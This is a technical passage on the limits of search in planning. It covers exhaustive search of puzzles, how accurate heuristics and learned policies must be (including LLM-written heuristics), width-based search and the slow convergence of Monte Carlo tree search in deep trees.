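Their program kept the positions on disk because they did not fit in memory. Looking up each new position on disk would have been far too slow, so the program wrote the successors of a whole level to thousands of files, putting all copies of the same position in the same file. It then loaded one file at a time into memory and removed the duplicates. It also deleted positions once it had expanded them, and stored four bits with each remaining position to mark the moves leading back to the previous level. This alone cut storage by a factor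 of more than 13. With a compact encoding, each position took up four bytes.

After several failed attempts, the search ran for 28 days and 8 hours on two processors and used up to 1.4 terabytes of disk space. A busy server with ordinary disks encounters unreadable data perhaps once in five years, but this search read and wrote so much that it did so almost weekly. Korf and Schultze solved the problem with redundant disks, which made the program almost 50% slower.

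Korf and Schultze found that the farthest positions are 80 moves from the start, and that there are 17 of them. The number of positions per level roughly doubles at first, from 946 at depth 9 to 1,948 at depth 10. By depth 30 it grows by a factor of only 1.7 per level, and it peaks at 784 billion at depth 53 before falling. Exponential growth ends when the graph runs out of new states, which in this puzzle happens while the search can still just fit on a large disk array. The five-by-five version has 25!/2 positions, about 740 billion times as many. Searching them all at the speed of Korf and Schultze's program would take nearly 60 billion years.

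The Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, four million times as many as the 15-puzzle. Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010), in *God's Number is 20*, proved that no position needs more than 20 moves, without searching the whole graph from one starting point. They divided the positions into 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each, so that each set fitted in the memory of a PC. They had to work through only about 56 million sets, because they chose the sets carefully and because rotating or mirroring a cube doesn't change how many moves it takes to solve.

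They also avoided looking for shortest solutions. Michael Reid had shown in 1995 that one position needs 20 moves, so it was enough to find some solution of at most 20 moves for every other position. A PC could check a billion positions per second this way, compared with two million per second for shortest solutions. The computation took about 35 years of processor time, which Google's computers completed in a few weeks. At the slower rate, it would have taken about 17,000 years. Because finding shortest solutions is so slow, the number of positions at each distance is known exactly only up to 15 moves, which covers about 0.2% of the total. Rokicki and colleagues estimate that two thirds of all positions are 18 moves from the solution.

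Merino and Subercaseaux (2025), in *A Demigod's Number for the Rubik's Cube*, point out that a computation of this size is very hard to reproduce. They propose a method that needs much less computation but gives a weaker result. The cube's state graph looks the same from every position, and in such graphs the largest distance is at most twice the average. They solved a random sample of positions with a modern solver, and the solutions averaged about 18.3 moves. This implies, with high confidence, that no position needs more than 36.

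Another way to save memory is to store sets of states instead of single states. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) does this for Connect Four, a two-player game won by getting four discs in a row. Strongly solving a game means finding the result of every position under best play. Böck's program describes all the positions after a given number of moves with a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that many positions can share. The memory saved depends on the problem. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had already proved that, with a natural encoding, the diagram for all Connect Four positions grows exponentially with the number of rows or columns.

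A given hardware speedup also adds only a fixed number of levels to the search. NVIDIA reports a record breadth-first search speed of 410 trillion edges per second, using 8,192 of its H100 processors on a graph of 2.2 trillion nodes. That graph was in memory from the start, whereas a planner has to generate its states as it goes. Even at that speed, a planner with ten actions per state would need three days to reach depth 20 and 86 years to reach depth 24.

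## How accurate a heuristic or a policy must be to guide a long search

A heuristic or a policy lets a planner skip most of the nodes that an unguided search would visit, but it is rarely exactly right, and how much its errors matter depends on the planner's aim. A heuristic that is off by a single step can be nearly useless for finding a provably shortest plan, but if any valid plan will do, it only has to rank states in a sensible order.

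### A* and IDA*

A* expands nodes in order of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of actions taken to reach the node and h is the heuristic's estimate of how many are still needed. The sum f therefore estimates the length of a whole plan through that node. Apart from this order, A* works like breadth-first search.

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining distance. With an admissible heuristic, the first goal that A* takes from the list completes a shortest plan. If a shorter plan existed, one of its nodes would still be on the list with an f no greater than that plan's length, so A* would have taken that node first.

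In the delivery problem, a simple admissible heuristic counts the remaining loading and unloading actions and ignores driving: two actions for a package waiting in A or B, one for a package in the truck, and none for a package in C. The initial state has h = 4, although the shortest plan has six actions. Loading package 1 gives g = 1 and h = 3, so f stays at 4, while driving to B or C first gives f = 5. A* expands the nine states with an f of 4 or 5, and then at least two with an f of 6, before it selects the goal for expansion. Breadth-first search has to expand all 31 states within five actions of the start.

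IDA*, Korf's iterative-deepening version of A*, runs repeated depth-first searches, each of which turns back wherever f exceeds a threshold. The first threshold is the heuristic value of the initial state, and each later threshold is the lowest f that exceeded the previous one. In the delivery problem, the thresholds are 4, 5 and 6.

For sliding-tile puzzles the classic heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. A stronger heuristic is the pattern database, as Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2014) explain in *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions*. The programmer simplifies the puzzle, for example by ignoring all but four of the tiles, and runs a breadth-first search backwards from the simplified goal. A table stores the distance from every simplified position to that goal, and the planner uses these distances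 as its estimates.

### What a heuristic saves

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp worked out in 2001 how many nodes IDA* expands, in a paper that Edelkamp (2002) reprinted in *Heuristic Search*. Suppose every action costs one step and the threshold is c. A node at depth i is within the threshold if its heuristic value is at most c − i. Let N_i be the number of nodes at depth i in the unguided tree, and P(x) the fraction of nodes with a heuristic value of at most x. The number of expansions is then

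N_0·P(c) + N_1·P(c − 1) + ... + N_c·P(0).

The formula needs a *consistent* heuristic, one whose value never drops by more than one in a single step. Otherwise IDA* may cut off a node whose descendants are within the threshold. If the tree has b^i nodes at depth i, one can take out the factor b^c, which leaves

b^c · (P(0) + P(1)/b + P(2)/b² + ... + P(c)/b^c).

The terms in the brackets soon become tiny, so their sum hardly changes as c grows. Writing this fixed fraction as b^(−k) gives a total of b^(c − k). The heuristic therefore makes the search k levels shallower, but each further step in the plan still multiplies the work by b.

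| Puzzle | Heuristic | Depth of the search | Unguided search with the same effort | Levels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | Manhattan distance | 31 | 21.8 | 9.2 |
| 15-puzzle | Manhattan distance | 50 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| 24-puzzle | Manhattan distance | 100 | about 51 | about 49 |
| Rubik's Cube | three pattern databases | 17 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

On the Rubik's Cube, the formula predicts 114.1 billion nodes for a threshold of 17, and the average in experiments was 114.8 billion. Saving 7.2 levels means about 120 million times fewer nodes, but an 18th move still makes the search 13 times as long. For the 24-puzzle, which has 24 tiles on a five-by-five board and solutions of about 100 moves, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^19 nodes, which would take about 50,000 years at the speed of the program used in the paper. As puzzles get larger, the number of levels saved grows, but so does the number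 left to search.

Edelkamp's *Prediction of Regular Search Tree Growth by Spectral Analysis* gives a short argument for the same conclusion. Searching with a heuristic is equivalent to searching without one after changing the weight of each step. A step that lowers h by one gets weight zero, a step that leaves it unchanged gets weight one, and a step that raises it by one gets weight two. Over a whole path these changes cancel, except for the difference between the first and last heuristic values. The heuristic can therefore reduce a path's total weight by at most the heuristic value of the initial state.

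The formula describes averages over many starting positions. Zahavi and colleagues ran IDA* on the Rubik's Cube with a threshold of 12 and one pattern database, for which the formula predicts 8.2 million expansions. Positions with a heuristic value of 5 took 30.4 million on average, and positions with a value of 9 took 3.5 million. An inconsistent heuristic can also need far fewer expansions than the formula predicts. By choosing at random among 24 symmetrical ways of reading the same pattern database, they cut the expansions at threshold 13 from 110 million to 10.9 million. Even so, going from threshold 12 to 13 multiplied the work by about 13 with either method, so the reduction allows a little less than one extra level of search.

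### Almost perfect heuristics

Unlike IDA*, A* recognises repeated states, and with a very accurate heuristic it can go almost straight to the goal. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that in a tree with a single goal, if the heuristic is wrong by at most a constant, the number of nodes A* expands grows only linearly with the length of the plan. Such a tree has only one right path, and each step away from it adds to f until A* stops expanding the detour.

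Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that this result does not carry over to common planning problems. They assumed a heuristic equal to the true distance minus a small constant, c. If the shortest plan has C steps, g plus the true distance equals C at every state on a shortest plan. With c = 1, f is therefore C − 1 at all of these states before the goal, and A* must expand every one of them to rule out a plan of C − 1 steps. The number of expansions thus depends on how many states lie on shortest plans, which in many problems grows exponentially with problem size.

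One of their examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. It can take the balls in any order, and all orders are equally good. With 16 balls, there are 12,870 different ways to have moved half of them. In an earlier version of the paper, Helmert and Röger (2007) also measured the number of states that A* must expand:

| Balls | Shortest plan | Reachable states | Expansions, error of 1 | Expansions, error of 3 |
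|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

With a heuristic error of three steps in 47, A* skips only 34 of ten million states, so it is hardly better than breadth-first search with a table. The same happens in Blocks World when the top block of a tower has to go to the bottom. The planner must take the tower apart and rebuild it, and it can set the other blocks down in any grouping of temporary towers, so with 15 blocks and an error of one, A* makes 103 million expansions.

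Real heuristics are usually much worse than this. For benchmark problems in which finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, P would equal NP if a heuristic could be both fast to compute and wrong by at most a constant. Helmert and Röger conclude that refining the heuristic is fruitless beyond a certain point. Removing needless choices helps more. If the planner treats all balls as interchangeable, and the two arms as well, the 16-ball problem has 96 states instead of ten million.

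Another option is to use a satisficing planner, which doesn't have to find a shortest plan. Two leading optimal planners of the time solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, the same 8 that breadth-first search could solve quickly. Satisficing planners solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

### Greedy search, plateaus and dead ends

Most satisficing planners use greedy best-first search, which ignores g and always expands the node with the lowest h. The size of the heuristic's errors therefore doesn't matter in itself. If every estimate were ten times too high, the search would expand the same nodes. Greedy search depends instead on whether h decreases along some path to the goal.

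*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which every state from which the goal is reachable has a successor with a lower heuristic value, and no such successor is a dead end (a state from which the goal is unreachable). A program can then repeatedly move to any successor with a lower value. If the values are whole numbers, it reaches the goal without backtracking, in at most as many steps as the heuristic value of the initial state.

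Few heuristics are that good, and greedy search commonly gets stuck on a *plateau*, a connected region of states with the same heuristic value. The heuristic that counts loading and unloading has a plateau at every trip because driving does not change the count. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a widely used planner, notes that the planner's greedy search behaves like breadth-first search when the heuristic is constant. The search effort on a plateau then depends mainly on the distance to the nearest *exit*, a state from which one action lowers the value.

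Suppose a truck has to collect 100 packages, each 12 stretches of road from the one before, and every junction offers three new roads. The heuristic counts the packages still to collect, so its value stays the same on the plateau between one pickup and the next. Searching each plateau takes at most about 800,000 nodes, because the search starts afresh after every pickup. Finding the whole 1,300-step plan takes about 80 million nodes, or 80 seconds at a million nodes per second. If the packages were 24 stretches apart, each one would take about five days. Fast Downward shortens such searches by giving priority to actions that its heuristic marks as promising, which lowers the branching factor on the plateau.

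A *local minimum* is a plateau whose neighbours all look worse, so the search has to move to a state that looks worse to leave it. The worst obstacles are dead ends that the heuristic does not recognise. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of such landscapes in benchmark problems, defines the exit distance of an unrecognised dead end as infinite. Greedy search may explore everything reachable from the dead end before trying anything else. *GONDOR to the Rescue* (2026) points out that large plateaus and misleading heuristic values can also fill the memory after the search has come close to the goal.

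### Heuristics written by language models

A good heuristic usually depends on the kind of problem, and for decades people either wrote one by hand for each kind or used a general method. A popular general method is the FF heuristic, which finds a plan as if actions never made any fact false and counts the actions in that plan. For the delivery problem it gives 6, which is correct.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics instead of plans. The prompt contained the rules of a family of problems, its smallest and largest training problems, two examples of heuristics for other families, and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times, ran each resulting Python function on 99 training problems with a five-minute limit per problem, and kept the function that solved the most. An error in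 the function can make the search slow but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies the rules.

The chosen functions were tested on 90 new problems from each of eight families, with 30 minutes for each problem. The new problems were much larger than the training problems. In Blocks World, the largest test problem had 488 blocks and the largest training problem had 29.

| Heuristic | Planner | Blocks World | Spanner | Other six families | All 720 |
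|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (breadth-first) | Python | 6 | 30 | 84 | 120 |
| FF | Python | 24 | 30 | 189 | 243 |
| Best of six general heuristics | C++ | 44 | 30 | 250 | 324 |
| Machine learning on training problems | C++ | 72 | 73 | 226 | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 66 | 70 | 237 | 373 |

In the Spanner domain, a single insight can help a search avoid dead ends. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end, and each spanner works only once. Walking past a needed spanner makes the problem unsolvable. The FF heuristic cannot detect this because it ignores that spanners are used up, so it treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts. The heuristic written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, assigns a separate spanner to each nut and adds a large number to its estimate if there are too few spanners.

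The advantage of R1's functions over the best general heuristic comes entirely from Blocks World and Spanner. In the other six families together, that heuristic solved slightly more problems, though it ran in a much faster planner. Among planners written in Python, R1's functions were also ahead of FF in those six families. But FF needed fewer expansions in Sokoban and Floortile, and it solved 10 Floortile problems to R1's 4.

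R1's functions found plans of up to 1,500 steps. Writing all 200 of its functions cost about six dollars, and the models were called only before the search. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses a similar method for problems with numerical quantities, where both the heuristic and the rules are Rust programs.

### Searching by novelty

A planner can also avoid most of the state graph without estimating the distance to the goal. IW(k), which Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced in 2012, is a breadth-first search that keeps a new state only if it makes some combination of at most k facts true for the first time. With k = 1, the state must contain a fact that no earlier state contained, while with k = 2 a new pair of facts is enough.

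Every surviving state uses up at least one combination, so there cannot be more surviving states than combinations. With 1,000 facts, the limit is 1,000 for k = 1, about 500,000 for k = 2 and about 167 million for k = 3. This limit does not depend on the length of the plan or the total number of states, which could be as high as 2^1000.

Whether IW(k) finds the goal depends on the problem's *width*. *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (2022) defines this as the smallest k for which a chain of fact combinations, each of at most k facts, leads from the initial state to the goal. Every shortest plan for one combination in the chain must become a shortest plan for the next when a single action is added. If the width is at most k, IW(k) finds a shortest plan. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) shows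 that the width is hard to determine in advance, so a planner tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The delivery problem shows a strength and a weakness of the method. To bring only package 1 to C, the truck has to load it and then be in C with the package on board. That is a new pair of facts but not a new single fact, so IW(1) fails and IW(2) succeeds. If both packages have to be in C, IW(2) fails too. By the time the truck arrives in C with both packages, the search has already reached states with the truck in C and package 1 on board, with the truck in C and package 2 on board, and with both packages on board. The new state therefore contains no new pair, and IW(2) discards it. The routes that deliver one package at a time fail in the same way. IW(3) succeeds, but because the problem only involves the locations of the truck and the two packages, IW(3) is the same as an ordinary breadth-first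 search with a table of visited states.

Many benchmark problems have a small width if the goal is a single fact, and *Hierarchical Width-Based Planning and Learning* (2021) reports that IW(1) or IW(2) solves them in practice. If the goal combines several facts, the width often grows with the size of the problem, according to *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A planner can try to achieve the goal facts one after another, but this fails if one of the steps has a large width or leads into a dead end. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) describes a more robust method, best-first width search, which orders nodes using both novelty and a heuristic.

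IW(k) cannot find very long plans when k is small, because a plan cannot have more states than the search keeps. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi has 30 facts of the form "disc 4 is on peg 2", and at most 435 single facts and pairs of facts can occur. IW(2) keeps a state only if one of these occurs in it for the first time, so it keeps at most 435 states and cannot find a plan of 1,023 moves.

### Learned policies

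Under a policy, the probability of a whole path, π, is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Levin tree search, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, expands nodes in order of

depth / π.

Suppose the policy gives the first action a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.49. After the first action, it gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each at every step. After the second, it gives a single action a probability of 1 at each step, and a goal follows two steps later. A depth-first search that tries the more probable action first, with a depth limit of 20, goes through about a million nodes in the first branch before it tries the second. Levin tree search instead expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to path probability. This ratio is 1/0.51 = 1.96 for the first action and 1/0.49 = 2.04 for the second. It is 2/0.255 = 7.84 for the next nodes in the first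 branch but only 3/0.49 = 6.12 for the goal, so the search reaches the goal after four expansions, including that of the initial state.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, who apply the method to the reasoning steps of language models, give a short proof of its main guarantee. If the cheapest goal has a cost of c, every node that the search expands before it has a depth of at most c times its probability. Each of these nodes lies on the path to some leaf of the expanded tree, so their number (without the initial state) is at most the sum of the leaves' depths. That sum is at most c times the sum of the leaves' probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The search therefore needs at most

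depth / π

expansions, for the goal where this number is lowest. If the policy gives the right action the same probability at every step, the limits are as follows:

| Probability of the right action | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10 | 111 | 2,720 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 273 | 23 million |
| 0.9 | 29 | 3.8 million | 6 × 10^48 |
| 0.5 | 10,240 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 10^304 |

For the search to stay within a million expansions, the policy must give the right action an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.91 for a plan of 100 steps, 0.993 for 1,000 steps and 0.9995 for 10,000 steps. The permitted error per step shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the length of the plan. Only steps where the policy is uncertain contribute to this error. If the policy is certain of the right action in 90 steps of a 100-step plan and gives it a probability of one half in the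 other 10, the search needs at most 102,400 expansions.

Having many equally good plans causes trouble here too. In the 16-ball Gripper problem, a sensible policy would spread its probability evenly over the balls the robot could pick up next. Each complete plan then has a probability of at most 1/16!, and the limit rises to about 10^15 expansions. Unless the search recognises repeated states, it must work through a vast number of half-finished plans, all with the same cost. Yet all of them lead to the goal, so a program that chose actions at random according to the policy would succeed at the first attempt.

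## Monte Carlo tree search and its slow convergence in deep trees

Monte Carlo tree search can work without a heuristic or a learned policy. It simulates sample plans with the outcome model, averages the rewards of the plans that start with each action, and then mostly samples plans that start with the actions with high averages. With enough samples, it settles on the best plan, but in a deep tree it can need far more samples than the tree has plans.

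### The four phases of an iteration

The program builds a search tree that starts with only the initial state and usually grows by one node per iteration. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each iteration into four phases. In *selection*, the program starts at the root and chooses actions until it reaches a node with an untried action. In *expansion*, it adds the node that this action leads to. In *simulation*, it continues from there to the end of the task, for example by taking random actions. In *backpropagation*, it goes back up the path, adding one to each node's visit count and updating the average rewards.

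The standard selection rule is UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. At every node on the way down, the program chooses the action with the highest score,

X + √(2 ln N / n),

where X is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has chosen it there, and N is the number of visits to the node. The square root is a bonus for actions with few trials. An untried action has an infinite score, so the program tries every action once before it compares them.

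Suppose a task takes three steps, with two possible actions at each, L and R, and gives a reward at the end. The plans that start with L have rewards of 0.5 (LLL), 0.6 (LLR), 0.4 (LRL) and 0.5 (LRR). Those that start with R have rewards of 0 (RLL), 0.2 (RLR), 0.1 (RRL) and 1 (RRR). The table shows eight iterations for one possible series of random rollouts. When neither action at a node has been tried, the program tries L first.

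| Iteration | Score of L | Score of R | Node added | Reward | L: visits, average | R: visits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | L | 0.6 | 1, 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | | | R | 0.2 | 1, 0.60 | 1, 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.38 | LL | 0.5 | 2, 0.55 | 1, 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.68 | RL | 0 | 2, 0.55 | 2, 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 1.28 | LR | 0.4 | 3, 0.50 | 2, 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.54 | 1.37 | LLL | 0.5 | 4, 0.50 | 2, 0.10 |
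| 7 | 1.45 | 1.44 | LRL | 0.4 | 5, 0.48 | 2, 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.49 | RR | 1 | 5, 0.48 | 3, 0.40 |

In the fourth iteration, L has the better average, but R has had fewer trials, and its larger bonus gives it the higher score. The same happens in the eighth iteration, which finds the best plan. If the program had to act at this point, it would still choose L, because R's average includes two poor plans. The ninth iteration goes to R again, with a score of 1.58 against 1.39 for L. Over many more iterations, the visits concentrate on RRR and raise R's average towards 1.

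The Go program AlphaGo and its successors use a bonus that depends on a learned policy. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, write the score as

X + c · P · √N / (n + 1),

where P is the policy's probability for the action, also called its prior, and c is a small constant such as 2 or 4. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and an action 10 of them. With c = 2, the bonus is 1.64 if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.9, and 0.18 if it gives 0.1. Under UCT, the bonus is 0.96 either way. In AlphaGo Zero, one of these successors, a neural network also estimates the value of each new node, which replaces the rollout.

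### Sparse sampling

Before UCT, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) described a planning method for simulators in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. It came with a guarantee and also worked when actions had random outcomes, but it was extremely slow. From the current state, the program calls the simulator C times for each of the k actions, then does the same from each resulting state, down to a depth of H steps. It then works back up the tree, averaging the values of the C sampled outcomes for each action and giving each state the value of its best action. This takes about (kC)^H simulator calls.

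The number of states does not appear in the formula and can even be infinite. The program needs only the average value of the states that could follow an action, and a small sample estimates that average well even though it represents the full set of states poorly. The depth, however, is in the exponent. With two actions and ten samples of each, five steps take 3.2 million calls and ten steps take about 10^13.

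The guarantee requires far larger samples. Suppose each reward is at most 1 and counts 10% less with every further step into the future, so that no plan can be worth more than 10. To come within 1 of the best value with two actions to choose from at each step, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, or about 10^872 simulator calls. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which is still more than 10^400 calls.

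If each action has a certain outcome, one sample per action is enough, and the method tries all k^H sequences. Merging identical states at the same level reduces the work when few states are reachable. But Kearns and colleagues also proved that the worst case requires at least on the order of 2^H calls, using much the same argument as for the combination lock.

### Choosing actions like slot machines

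Sparse sampling samples hopeless actions as often as good ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that ruling out half of the actions at every step would reduce the work by a factor of 2^D over D steps. To decide which actions to neglect, they treat every node of the tree as a row of slot machines, one per action, with unknown average payouts. A gambler wants to find the best machine while losing as little as possible on the others. The total loss over all trials is called the *regret*.

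UCT uses the score of an earlier slot-machine algorithm, UCB1, whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. For a large class of payouts, no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly. According to Zhang and colleagues, if an action is worse than the best by Δ, UCB1 tries it about 2 ln T / Δ² times in T trials when T is large. For a difference of 0.1 and a million trials, that is about 2,800 times.

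Simulating a bad plan uses only computing time, so low regret during the search matters less to a planner than the loss from the action it finally takes. *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) calls this loss *simple regret* and treats it as the better measure when only the final decision counts. For similar reasons, Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for planning one action at a time.

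### The convergence theorem

A slot machine has fixed odds, but the rewards returned from a node in a tree depend on choices further down, which change as the program learns. Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers this case for problems with a horizon of D steps and rewards between 0 and 1, provided the bonus is D times as large as the one above. As the number of iterations n grows, the average reward at the root approaches the true value of the initial state, with an error of order ln n / n, and the probability of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero.

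Both statements apply to a fixed tree as the number of iterations grows without limit. The analysis contains a constant, N₀, the number of visits a node needs before the bonus outweighs the drift in its average rewards. The proof requires N₀ to be finite but gives no useful upper bound on it, and N₀ can grow with the depth of the tree. A user therefore cannot tell from a formula of order ln n / n whether a 25-step problem takes a thousand iterations or more than any computer could ever run.

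In practice the growth was exponential but moderate. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, with a bonus adapted to each node's depth. The number of iterations it needed to find the right first move grew roughly as B^(D/2), for B moves per position and a tree of depth D. Alpha-beta search, the standard exhaustive method for two-player games, grows at about the same rate. With two moves per position, a depth of 20 takes about a thousand iterations, and a depth of 80 takes about 10^12.

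The proof also has a gap, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It assumes that the probability of large deviations of the regret from its expected value falls exponentially, but the lemma it uses to support this requires independence that does not hold in a tree. Earlier researchers had shown that even for ordinary slot machines, this probability falls only polynomially under UCB1. The logarithmic bonus may therefore be too small.

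### A chain of tempting exits

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a problem, known as the D-chain, on which UCT is extremely slow. Orseau and Munos later corrected an error in the calculation and extended it to the rule used by the AlphaGo family. The D-chain has D decision points in a row, and at each one the program can continue or leave. Leaving at the first point gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, leaving at the second gives (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time gives a reward of 1. With D = 25, the rewards for leaving are 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and so on.

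Until the program reaches the end, it always earns less by going on than it would have earned by leaving immediately. Leaving therefore has the higher average reward at every point, and only the bonus makes the program go on. Coquelin and Munos first considered a bonus of √(√N / n), which grows faster than UCT's.

Let m(d) be the number of iterations that have gone on at least d times, so m(0) is the total. The first iteration to reach the end goes on at every point of the chain, so just before it starts, the score for going on must be at least as high as the score for leaving at each point.

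After going on d − 1 times, the search can exit for a reward of 1 − d/D. The average reward for going on is at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, because that is the best reward from a later exit and no iteration has reached the final reward of 1 yet. So for the search to go on again, the bonus for going on must exceed the bonus for exiting by at least 1/D.

An action with a larger bonus has been tried less often, so the program has left at this point at least as often as it has gone on. This gives m(d − 1) ≥ 2m(d).

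The bonus for going on must itself be at least 1/D, so √(√m(d − 1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D. Squaring gives √m(d − 1) ≥ m(d)/D², and squaring again gives m(d − 1) ≥ m(d)²/D⁴. Together,

m(d − 1) ≥ max(2m(d), m(d)²/D⁴).

The program has visited the last point once before and left it, so m(D − 1) = 1. The bound doubles at each point back towards the start until it exceeds 2D⁴, and after that each step back squares it and divides it by D⁴. For D = 25, D⁴ is 390,625. The bound doubles 20 times, to 1,048,576 at m(4). The next values are 2.8 million, 20 million and 1.05 billion, and m(0) is at least 2.8 × 10¹².

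The AlphaGo-family rule gives m(d − 1) ≥ max(2m(d), (m(d)/(cD))²) if the policy assigns both actions equal probability. The constant c includes the prior of one half, and the count starts from m(D − 1) = 2. The squaring begins much earlier because cD is much smaller than D². The table gives the minimum number of iterations for c = 2, next to the number of complete plans in a binary tree of the same depth.

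| D | Plans in the full tree | Bonus √(√N / n) | AlphaGo-family rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 4.7 × 10^8 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 524,288 | 5 × 10^107 |
| 25 | 34 million | 2.8 × 10^12 | over 10^2,100 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4.7 × 10^111 | over 10^46,800 |

At a million plans per second, a breadth-first search of the 25-step tree takes about half a minute, while Monte Carlo tree search with the bonus √(√N / n) takes at least 33 days. At 30 steps, breadth-first search takes 18 minutes, and the minimum time for Monte Carlo tree search is too long to be physically meaningful. At 20 steps, this particular lower bound is no longer than the time exhaustive search takes.

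These figures come from iterating the inequalities directly and differ from the published examples. Orseau and Munos give 2^1024 for D = 25 with the bonus √(√N / n), but their closed formula gives only 2^16 because it is looser than the inequality behind it. The 2007 paper gives 10^156,837 for D = 20 because the power of D in the denominator grows too slowly in its repeated squaring.

With the original UCT bonus, the same argument gives √(2 ln m(d − 1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D, and so

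m(d − 1) ≥ exp(m(d)/(2D²)).

Here the bound grows exponentially from one point to the next instead of being squared. For D = 15, UCT needs at least 460 million iterations. For D = 16, the minimum has more than 7,500 digits. The larger bonus in Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem, D times the usual one, only delays this rapid growth. At D = 25 the bound is 17 million, but at D = 30 it passes 10^265 with two points of the chain remaining.

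The known upper limits on UCT's running time have the same form. *Agent-UCT* (2026) proves a regret bound for UCT in Lean, with explicit constants. One step of the proof shows that every action at a node has been tried more than m times after a certain number of visits to the node. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and the usual exploration bonus, that number is about 1.6 billion for m = 10, and it grows exponentially with m. A child node needs that many visits of its own to guarantee the same for its actions, but it gets only a share of its parent's visits, so each level adds another exponential.

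### How far the counterexample reaches

The D-chain as described is easy to solve. Its outcomes are deterministic, so one visit reveals an exit's reward, and a program that never repeats a finished plan reaches the end of a 25-step chain in 26 iterations. Orseau and Munos acknowledge this. To keep the problem hard, they make every exit lead into an endless tree where all paths earn the same reward, so there are always new plans to try.

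If the tree has a finite depth, the program can mark a subtree as solved once it has tried every plan in it, and skip it in later iterations. Every iteration then ends in a new leaf, so the search takes at most 2^D iterations on a binary tree of depth D, even with the worst possible rewards. This avoids the double-exponential worst case, but the limit still grows exponentially with depth. The method works only if outcomes are certain, because one visit does not reveal the average of a random reward.

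The figures for the AlphaGo-family rule also assume an uninformative policy. If the policy instead gives going on a probability of 0.9 at every point, and the constant in the rule is 4, the exits need only about a ninth as many trials as going on. The minimum count then grows by 11% per point instead of doubling, and for D = 25 the inequalities no longer rule out success within a few dozen iterations. But the squaring returns in longer chains, and at D = 130 the minimum has hundreds of digits. If the policy gives leaving a probability of 0.9, the count grows tenfold per point even before the squaring starts.

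The scale of the rewards also matters, because the bonus doesn't adjust to it. With exit rewards of D − 1, D − 2 and so on instead of fractions of 1, a search using the bonus √(√N / n) needs at least 2^(2^(D−2)) iterations, which is about 10^77 for a chain of ten steps. A real problem would rarely mislead a planner at every step, as the D-chain does, but a few misleading steps near the root are enough to cause long delays.

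### Replacing the average

Convergence is slow because each node's value is an average, and one excellent plan hardly changes the average of a thousand mediocre ones. Coquelin and Munos's Flat-UCB algorithm passes the maximum up the tree instead. It computes an average plus a bonus only at the leaves and gives every other node the highest score among its successors. Its regret is at most of order 2^D/Δ, up to a logarithmic factor, where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best leaf. The algorithm avoids the double exponential but may still have to try every leaf.

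Taking the maximum also has a weakness when rewards are random, because it tends to favour lucky results. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested such a method on game trees, sampling moves at random and giving each position the value of the best result for the player to move. It chose wrong moves more often than plain averaging of random games did, although it would eventually have converged.

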